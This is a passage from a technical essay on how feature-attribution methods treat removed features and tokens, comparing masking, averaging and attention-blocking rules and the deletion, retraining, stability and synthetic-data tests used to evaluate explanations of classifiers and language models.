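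If we remove several words, we have to sample their replacements together so that they fit each other. For example, if we remove "either" and "or" from "either funny or moving" and sample each replacement separately, we could get "both funny or moving", which is ungrammatical even though each word is plausible in its own place.

### Whether a model can treat a placeholder as absence

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argued in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a model's output for off-distribution text, such as text with missing words, depends partly on accidents like its random starting weights. An explanation based on that output then misleads readers, who expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. To fix this, they proposed including texts with missing words in the training data. They also compared five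 ways of removing words and found that some took the text further off-distribution than others. They tested text classifiers, so their results may not carry over to large autoregressive models.

Qin and colleagues (2026) write that replacing a word with a mask token in those larger models removes the word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". However, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that autoregressive models have no suitable token, because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as an absence of information.

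Qin and colleagues' claim is hard to accept because of the tokens they used. They chose each model's token for unknown words where they could and a padding token otherwise, neither of which is a mask token in BERT's sense. For 24 of their 50 models, the chosen token also marks the end of a text. A model that has learned to expect an unrelated text after this marker may give less weight to what came before it. Replacing "not" with the marker could then also weaken the influence of "The film was".

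The token also varies within some of their comparisons. They report that larger models react less to small changes in a prompt's format, based partly on the six Qwen3 models. Four of those models used the end-of-text marker, while the 8B and 14B models used a token meant for padding images.

Qin and colleagues do check their method, but the check can't settle this question. They split the output into effects of groups of words. For the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, the joint effect of the two words is

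$$v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\varnothing).$$

They prove that these effects add up to the model's output for every masked version of the text. But this is true for any $v$, so it would hold even if the mask token badly distorted the model's output. They also find that most of the effects are tiny, but the theory they cite to explain this assumes that the model performs well on masked inputs.

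Madsen and colleagues base their case on how Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model built by their company, Guide Labs, is trained. During training, they pick a random number $t$ between 0 and 1, replace each token with a mask token with probability $t$, and have the model predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. Whether a token is hidden doesn't depend on the text, so the best possible prediction is the conditional probability of the hidden tokens given the visible ones. If training succeeded perfectly, a single run with a mask token would therefore give the same result as averaging over all plausible words.

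This way of hiding tokens also suits Shapley values, which give every set size the same total weight. Among $n$ tokens, the probability of hiding exactly $k$ is

$$\int_0^1 \binom{n}{k} t^k (1-t)^{n-k}\,dt = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

so every number of hidden tokens is equally common. Steerling's developers draw $t$ separately for each block of text, so this holds within each block.

I think Madsen and colleagues have the better argument, although it only explains why a trained mask token should work and doesn't measure how badly other placeholders do. Sridhar and colleagues' finding that a filler word shifted Llama's answers to exam questions also supports Madsen's argument. But ordinary training data include fill-in-the-blank exercises and transcripts marked "illegible", so an autoregressive model may have learned something about missing words.

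Steerling's own explanations also use inputs that its training doesn't cover. They use integrated gradients, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline and the real word's embedding as the end point. The model was trained only on the two ends of the path between them, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as made up of states it was trained on. For example, an embedding 30 per cent of the way from the mask token to "not" is neither the mask token's embedding nor a word's. Replacing the word outright would avoid the problem.

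For people who need to explain an existing model, Madsen and colleagues point to earlier work that added masking during fine-tuning. They expect this to give weaker guarantees than masking throughout training. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the explanation describes the fine-tuned version.

### Using the model's own probabilities

Unlike the lender's model, which had no information about how likely an applicant was to have savings, an autoregressive language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, including the prompt. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to average over plausible tokens without a placeholder or a second model.

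Let $p$ be the prompt and $r$ the model's response. The score of the token at position $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p_{-i})},$$

where $p_{-i}$ is the prompt with that token unknown and every other token in its original position. The response stays fixed, and we ask how likely the model would have been to produce it. The denominator is an average over all tokens $w$ in the vocabulary:

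$$\Pr(r \mid p_{-i}) = \sum_w \Pr(r \mid p \text{ with } w \text{ at } i)\; B(w).$$

To get the probability of the response for a given $w$, we put $w$ into the prompt and multiply the probabilities of the response's tokens. $B(w)$ is harder, because it is the probability of $w$ given the text on both sides, and an autoregressive model predicts only from the left. Bayes' rule solves this:

$$B(w) \propto \Pr(w \mid p_{<i})\;\Pr(p_{>i} \mid p_{<i}, w).$$

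We multiply the probability of $w$ after the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens once $w$ is in place. Suppose that after "The film was", the model gives "not" a probability of 4 per cent and "very" 10 per cent. Suppose also that "only funny but moving" is 5,000 times as likely after "not" as after "very". If these are the only candidates,

$$B(\text{not}) = \frac{0.04 \times 5000}{0.04 \times 5000 + 0.10} \approx 0.9995.$$

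This limits how much credit "not" can get. One term in the sum for the denominator belongs to the actual token, so the denominator is at least $\Pr(r \mid p)\,B(p_i)$. It follows that

$$A_i \le -\log B(p_i),$$

which is about 0.0005 for "not", whatever the response. In "The film was not good", suppose that "not" has a probability of 0.2 given the other words and "very" has 0.8. If the response is "negative", with probability 0.9 after "not" and 0.05 after "very", the denominator is 0.22 and the score is about 1.41.

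Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Tokens with scores near zero, meaning they had little effect on the response, were mostly easy to predict from the rest of the text. In the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, more of these tokens were hard to predict. Shilpika and colleagues take this as a sign of incomplete training. I am less sure, because even for a perfectly trained model, a character's first name can be hard to guess and still make no difference to the answer.

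A score can also be negative, meaning the response would be more likely, on average, with other tokens in that place. One prompt began with the label "Passage" and asked when NASA launched the Cassini probe. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave the right year but then started to discuss the grammar of "the sentence". The second token of "Passage", "age", had a negative score, and "entence", as in "Sentence", fit better. Changing the label to "Sentence", or even to "Passentence", led to a more coherent answer. Shilpika and colleagues conclude that the "Passage" format was probably rare in the training data. The original response's mention of a sentence may matter just as much, since the label "Sentence" would naturally make it more likely.

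The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because, for every position in the prompt, the model has to process the text once for each token in its vocabulary, which is about 50,000 times for GPT-2. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which a company's chatbot may not provide. The probabilities that chat models assign to prompts may also be poor, because developers usually fine-tune these models to predict answers and not users' prompts.

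### Predicting the effect of blocked attention

Blocking attention needs only one run for each set of removed tokens, but even this adds up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that estimating each token's effect on a single response takes at least 32 runs. Their method, AT2, learns to predict the effects from attention weights that the model has already calculated. The score of a token or passage $i$ is

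$$w_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_i^{(\ell, h)},$$

where $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention that the response pays to $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a coefficient for that head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues block each token with probability one half and record how likely the original response still is. They add up the scores of the kept tokens and adjust the coefficients until these sums correlate with the log-odds of the response. They use 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or 64,000 runs. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one run. Compared with 32 runs per response, the method saves time overall after about 2,000 responses.

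Using a separate coefficient for each head helps because the heads do different things. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head attended to the three distances he had kicked, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging all the heads gave poor results for this model. AT2 did about as well as making many removals for each response and measuring their effects.

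These results show that AT2 predicts the effects of removal well. They can't show that blocking attention is the right way to remove a word, because the correct answers in the test also come from blocking attention. Adding up scores also misses interactions between words. For example, blocking "not" alone leaves faint praise, but blocking both "not" and "only" leaves "The film was funny but moving", which is close to the original. With half the tokens blocked at random, the model may be left with something like "The was only moving".

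### Images and text in one prompt

Some models accept images as well as text. Image researchers often blur a removed region, while text researchers use special tokens, so explaining such a model requires either a separate rule for each or one that works for both. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces both image patches and words with the embedding of the model's padding token.

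Existing methods tend to rank words above the parts of the image that matter. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two of these methods ranked no image patch among the top ten tokens. To correct this imbalance, Yuan and colleagues measure how far the log-probability of the response falls when they replace the image ($D_I$), the text ($D_T$) or both ($D_{IT}$). They divide $D_{IT}$ between image and text with the two-feature Shapley formula, then rescale the scores of the image patches so that the image's share of the total score matches its share of $D_{IT}$.

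The balance between image and text depends on how padding affects the model. Suppose the log-probability falls by 2 without the image ($D_I$), 6 without the text and 7 without either ($D_{IT}$). The image's contribution is the average of 2 and 7 − 6, which is 1.5, and the text's is 5.5, so the image's share is 21 per cent. If padding also disrupts the model when it replaces an image, and this adds 2 to $D_I$ and $D_{IT}$, the image's share rises to 39 per cent although the model relies on the image no more than before. Blurring the image could cause the opposite error, because the large shapes would remain and $D_I$ would be too small.

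## Whether the choice changes explanations, and whether tests can decide it

For the applicant with a steady job and savings, whose score is 0.9, three common removal rules lead to these Shapley values:

| Removal rule | $v(\varnothing)$ | Job | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Marginal average | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Conditional average | 0.64 | 0.144 | 0.116 | 0.26 |

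All three rules rank the job above savings. The values are about three times as large with zeros because they add up to the gap between 0.9 and 0.1, the score of someone with neither feature. With the other two rules, they add up to the gap between 0.9 and the average score, 0.64. The job's share of the total is about 62 per cent with zeros or the marginal average, and 55 per cent with the conditional average.

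For an applicant with a job but no savings, whose score is 0.5, even the ranking of the two features depends on the rule. With zeros, her job gets 0.4 and her lack of savings gets 0, because having no savings already matches the baseline. With the conditional average, her job gets 0.235 and her lack of savings gets $-0.375$, which makes it the main reason she scored below average.

### Explanations of census records

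In 2021, Covert and colleagues published experiments comparing removal rules on real data. In one, they trained a model made of many decision trees on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model used only 12 features, so they could also train a separate model for every set of features. They then explained the predictions for 256 people and measured the average distance between explanations that differed only in the removal rule.

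Two rules gave explanations that differed from the rest. One replaced removed features with fixed values (the mean for continuous features and the most common value for the others), and the other drew replacements uniformly. The other four rules, which used the product of marginals, the joint marginal average, a surrogate model and separately trained models, gave fairly similar explanations. The two marginal versions were almost identical, which Covert and colleagues take to mean that the features were only weakly related or that the model didn't pick up the relationships.

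On data like these, avoiding an arbitrary baseline may matter more than choosing between the marginal and conditional averages. But the distances exaggerate how differently the rules divide the credit. In the lender's first table, the explanations with zeros and with the marginal average are 0.39 apart, although the job's share hardly changes. Those with the marginal and conditional averages are only 0.02 apart, although the share changes more. Explanations with fixed values can be far from the others simply because they start from a different $v(\varnothing)$.

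Covert and colleagues also treated the explanations from separately trained models as the truth and checked which other rule came closest. The surrogate did best on average, in both correlation and squared error, but occasionally made large errors. This is useful evidence that a surrogate can approximate the conditional average, but it doesn't support choosing the conditional average over the marginal one, because someone who prefers the marginal average would not accept the separately trained models as the truth.

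Whole explanation methods can disagree much more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, who found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Those methods differ in more than how they remove features, so this correlation doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from removal.

### Deletion and insertion tests

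One way to compare explanations that disagree is to test them against the model. A deletion test removes features one at a time, from the highest ranked to the lowest, and records the model's output or error after each step. If the ranking is good, performance should drop sharply early on. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so performance should recover early. In both tests, the area under the resulting curve gives a single score.

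Anyone who runs these tests has to choose a removal rule for them, and that choice can decide the winner. Take the applicant with a job but no savings. Ranked by size, zeros put her job first and the conditional average puts her savings first. A one-step deletion test removes the top feature and measures how far the score moves in either direction:

| Rule used in the test | Change when we remove her job | Change when we remove her savings | Better explanation |
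|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 0.4 | 0 | zeros |
| Conditional average | 0.267 | 0.343 | conditional average |

Each explanation scores best on the test that uses its own removal rule. This is circular, because the explanation ranks features by the effect of removing them under that rule, and the test then measures how well it predicts the same effect.

Covert and colleagues demonstrated this with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to recognise the digits and explained its loss, a measure of its error, on 100 of them. They then ran insertion and deletion tests with three removal rules: replacing pixels with zeros, using a surrogate, and using a new model trained on images with missing pixels. Because the curves track the loss, a good explanation has a high deletion score and a low insertion score. These are the results for explanations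 that use Shapley values:

| Rule used in the explanation | Zeros: deletion | Zeros: insertion | Surrogate: deletion | Surrogate: insertion | New model: deletion | New model: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.286 | 0.134 | 0.466 | 0.100 | 0.690 | 0.054 |
| Uniform | 5.003 | 0.424 | 0.720 | 0.038 | 0.833 | 0.034 |
| Product of marginals | 5.611 | 0.224 | 0.888 | 0.027 | 1.060 | 0.024 |
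| Joint marginal | 6.797 | 0.125 | 1.451 | 0.025 | 1.781 | 0.023 |
| Surrogate | 4.443 | 0.347 | 3.151 | 0.014 | 3.728 | 0.015 |

When the deletion test masks pixels with zeros, the explanation based on zeros scores 10.286 and the one based on a surrogate scores 4.443, the worst of the five. When the test uses the surrogate, the surrogate explanation does better, scoring 3.151 against 0.466 for zeros. The advantage of matching the test's removal method is less clear in the insertion test with zeros, where the explanation based on the joint marginal average does as well as the one based on zeros.

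Blank pixels help explain the reversal. A written four is open at the top and a nine is closed, so the blank area at the top of a four is good evidence that it isn't a nine. Those pixels are already zero, so an explanation that removes pixels by setting them to zero assigns them no importance, and a test that removes pixels the same way can't detect the omission. A surrogate can treat the same pixels as unknown, so removing them can affect its prediction.

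The size of the scores also suggests that the zeros do more than hide information. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a model that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of about 2.3. Deletion can push the loss higher by leaving only the misleading pixels, but an average of 10.3 means the network often confidently chose a wrong digit. That looks a lot like missingness bias, and it makes the explanation score better on the test.

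The third test's results are close to those of the surrogate test, although it seems fairer because none of the explanations used the new model. Covert and colleagues explain that both models approximate the conditional average, so the third test also favours explanations based on that average. The third test also measures how much information the pixels carry about the digit, which may differ from how the original network uses them.

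The joint marginal average comes second in all three deletion tests, but doing fairly well on several tests with different biases is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

More recent work has found the same problem elsewhere. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of image explanation methods in insertion and deletion tests depends heavily on how the tests fill in removed pixels. Value Zeroing, a method for language models, scores a feature by the effect of zeroing it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) says this method should in theory set the upper limit in tests that record the change in the predicted probability, because it measures that same effect. Strictly, this holds only for the first feature removed, since the effect of removing the second can depend on the first. The paper instead counts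 how often the predicted class changes, which it says may weaken Value Zeroing's advantage.

A test is less open to this objection when it matches the task. In their last experiment, Covert and colleagues used the activity of 100 randomly chosen genes in 510 breast cancer patients to predict tumour type. They ranked the genes with each method and trained new models on only the top gene, the top two, and so on up to 20. The surrogate with Shapley values gave the best results overall, and uniform draws did consistently badly. This directly tests how well a method finds a few genes that predict tumour type, but it doesn't show which genes the original model relied on.

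### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to separate the loss of information from the network's confusion at altered images. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30 per cent, with the average colour.
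3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better explanation.

A network retrained on images with grey pixels can learn to ignore those pixels. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with grey, the accuracy of an existing ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A network retrained on the altered photographs reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the photographs, and most of the original fall happened because the altered photographs were unfamiliar to the existing network.

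They also tried the test on made-up data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They ranked the 12 useless features first, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75 per cent of the features had been removed and the informative ones started to go.

In ROAR tests on three collections of photographs, three well-known methods, including integrated gradients, found informative pixels no better than random choice did. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine explanations of several noisy copies of an image, did much better.

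ROAR measures how much a new model can learn without the removed features. If the lender's database records savings twice and the program reads only the first record, a retrained program can use the second one and do just as well. The first record then scores as unimportant, although the original program depends on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one explained, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is gone. They recommend testing several levels of removal to look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

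A retrained network can also learn from the outline of a removed region, such as the silhouette of a greyed-out bird. Accuracy might then stay high because the explanation marked the bird so precisely.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, raise a more basic objection based on suppressor variables, which improve predictions only by removing noise from other features. In one of their examples, the outcome $Y$ and the feature $X_2$ are unrelated, and a second feature is $X_1 = Y - X_2$. A model can recover $Y$ perfectly by adding the two features, even though $X_2$ alone gives no information about $Y$.

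Suppose $Y$ and $X_2$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. With both features, the model is always right. Without $X_2$, the best retrained model is right only half the time when $X_1 = 0$, which happens in half of cases, so its accuracy falls to 75 per cent. ROAR, a removal test, would therefore score an explanation higher for giving credit to $X_2$. According to Haufe and colleagues, SHAP gives credit to features like $X_2$ whether it uses the marginal or the conditional average, and LIME and permutation tests also give them credit.

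Haufe and colleagues consider it a mistake to credit a suppressor, because people read importance as a connection with the outcome. The credit is still correct as a description of what the model needs, as in the breakfast example, where carbohydrate intake was the suppressor. But Haufe and colleagues are right that we should define a correct explanation before testing for it, and that a fall in accuracy can't provide the definition.

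### Stability

Another approach is to ask whether an explanation changes too easily. Lin and colleagues derived limits on how far explanations can move when the input or the model changes slightly. They assume that the model's output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs, and that it always lies between $-B$ and $B$. For Shapley values with $d$ features, they prove that

$$\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(f, x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\; C\, \|x - x'\|,$$

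where

$$C = \begin{cases} L & \text{with a fixed baseline or the marginal average,} \\ L + 2BM & \text{with the conditional average.}\end{cases}$$

The extra term appears because changing a kept feature also changes which replacements fit it. $M$ limits how quickly the distribution of replacements can shift as the kept values change, and it is zero when the features are independent. For two features that have a joint normal distribution with variances of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, the formula becomes $M = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2\rho/(1-\rho^2)}$. If the output is a probability, so that $B = 1$, the extra term is about 1.2 at a correlation of 0.5 and 3.1 at 0.9.

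The conditional average does better when the model changes and the input stays the same. The limit is then

$$\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(f', x)\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\; \max |f - f'|,$$

but the inputs over which we take the maximum depend on the rule. With the conditional average, only realistic inputs count. With a baseline or the marginal average, all inputs count, including combinations that never occur.

Lin and colleagues checked both results on simulated data with four features, the first two of which were identical. When they changed the inputs, the conditional average produced the largest shifts in the explanations. They then compared two models that differed only in whether they used the first feature or its copy. The conditional explanations were nearly the same for both models, while the other explanations could differ a lot. The gap narrowed as they made the two features less alike.

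These limits describe the worst case, and Lin and colleagues call them conservative. With identical features, the changes they observed were finite, even though the theoretical limit for the conditional average is infinite. In practice, the model may matter more than the removal rule. In networks trained on data about 4,898 white wines, they found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the explanations more stable under all three rules.

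Whether stability is good depends on whether we want an explanation that is true to the model or to the data. An explanation that gave every feature the same score for every model would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

To guard against that, Lin and colleagues ran a sanity check proposed by Adebayo and colleagues. They gradually replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and compared the explanations before and after. The removal-based explanations ended up almost uncorrelated with the originals, as they should. For integrated gradients on the wine data, the correlation stayed around 0.5 even when the whole network was random. The check can detect an explanation that ignores what the model learned, but it doesn't determine which removal rule to use.

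### Data with known answers

Some recent evaluations avoid removing features by building data in which the important features are known in advance. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, placed on busy *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds. The class depends only on the shape, so an explanation that highlights the background is wrong. In an ordinary photograph of a bird, such an explanation could be correct, because the network might be using the background.

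The software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) does much the same for measurements over time. It adds a distinctive pattern to a background signal and records where. If nothing else distinguishes the classes, an accurate model probably relies on that pattern.

These tests can catch serious errors without favouring a removal rule. If a feature is unrelated to all the others and the model doesn't use it, a fixed baseline, the marginal average and the conditional average all give it a Shapley value of zero. An explanation that gives it substantial credit is wrong under all three. But a map of where the pattern is doesn't show how much credit each part should get. Even the location can be ambiguous, since telling a filled circle from an empty one requires looking inside the outline.

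When a test supplies exact scores, the choice of removal rule can return through the answer key. One of the datasets in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) has 20 features, of which five determine the class and 15 are noise. For each of the five, the correct score is proportional to

$$|W_{c,j}\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)|,$$

where $W_{c,j}$ is the feature's weight for class $c$ and $\bar{x}_j$ is its mean. A feature at its mean therefore deserves no credit by definition. An explanation with a different baseline could describe the model correctly and still lose marks. The weights also come from the rule that generated the data, while the explanations describe a neural network trained on those data, which may have learned something slightly different.

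*XAI-Units* (2025) addresses that second problem. It argues that researchers can trust known answers only when they pair the data with handcrafted models, because equally accurate models can use the features differently. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier benchmarks for tabular data. Some define the correct answers independently of the model, and others work only with particular explanation methods.

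Handcrafting the model is an improvement, but the correct answer still depends on which of the two senses of removal we choose. For the lender's program that reads only the job, the answer key could list either 0 or 0.079 for savings.

Known answers become much more useful once we have chosen a rule. For example, Olsen and Christensen used simulations to test how accurately different methods estimate the conditional average.

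### What to report

If tests can't choose the rule, readers at least need to know which one an analyst used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July 2026, proposes a checklist of ten items for studies that report feature importance. Its authors offer it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. For the lender's explanation with the marginal average, the entries could look like this:

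| Item to report | Example for the lender |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | the two-feature model, with scores between 0 and 1 |
| 2. Features and display | job and savings separately, with positive and negative values |
| 3. Baseline or reference data | all applicants |
| 4. Meaning of a missing feature | marginal average |
| 5. Sets of features or sampling scheme | all four sets |
| 6. Mathematical conditions met and not met | the four Shapley conditions; an unused input gets zero |
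| 7. Approximation and uncertainty | exact calculation from the table of shares |
| 8. Sanity checks | whether the values change when the model's parameters are random |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | results of at least one test of each |
| 10. Known weaknesses | job and savings are related, so the average gives too much weight to people with only one |

The third and fourth items would be enough to tell apart the three explanations of our first applicant. The ninth also needs to include how the test removed features, because a deletion score means little without that information. In the MNIST experiment, the same explanation scored 10.286 or 0.466 depending on the removal method.

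One of the survey's own examples shows how easy it is to overlook sampling error. It describes a credit-risk model explained using TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows, and reports that the computation is exact and has no sampling error. The computation is exact for those rows, but if they are a sample from a larger training set, a different 1,000 rows would give slightly different values.
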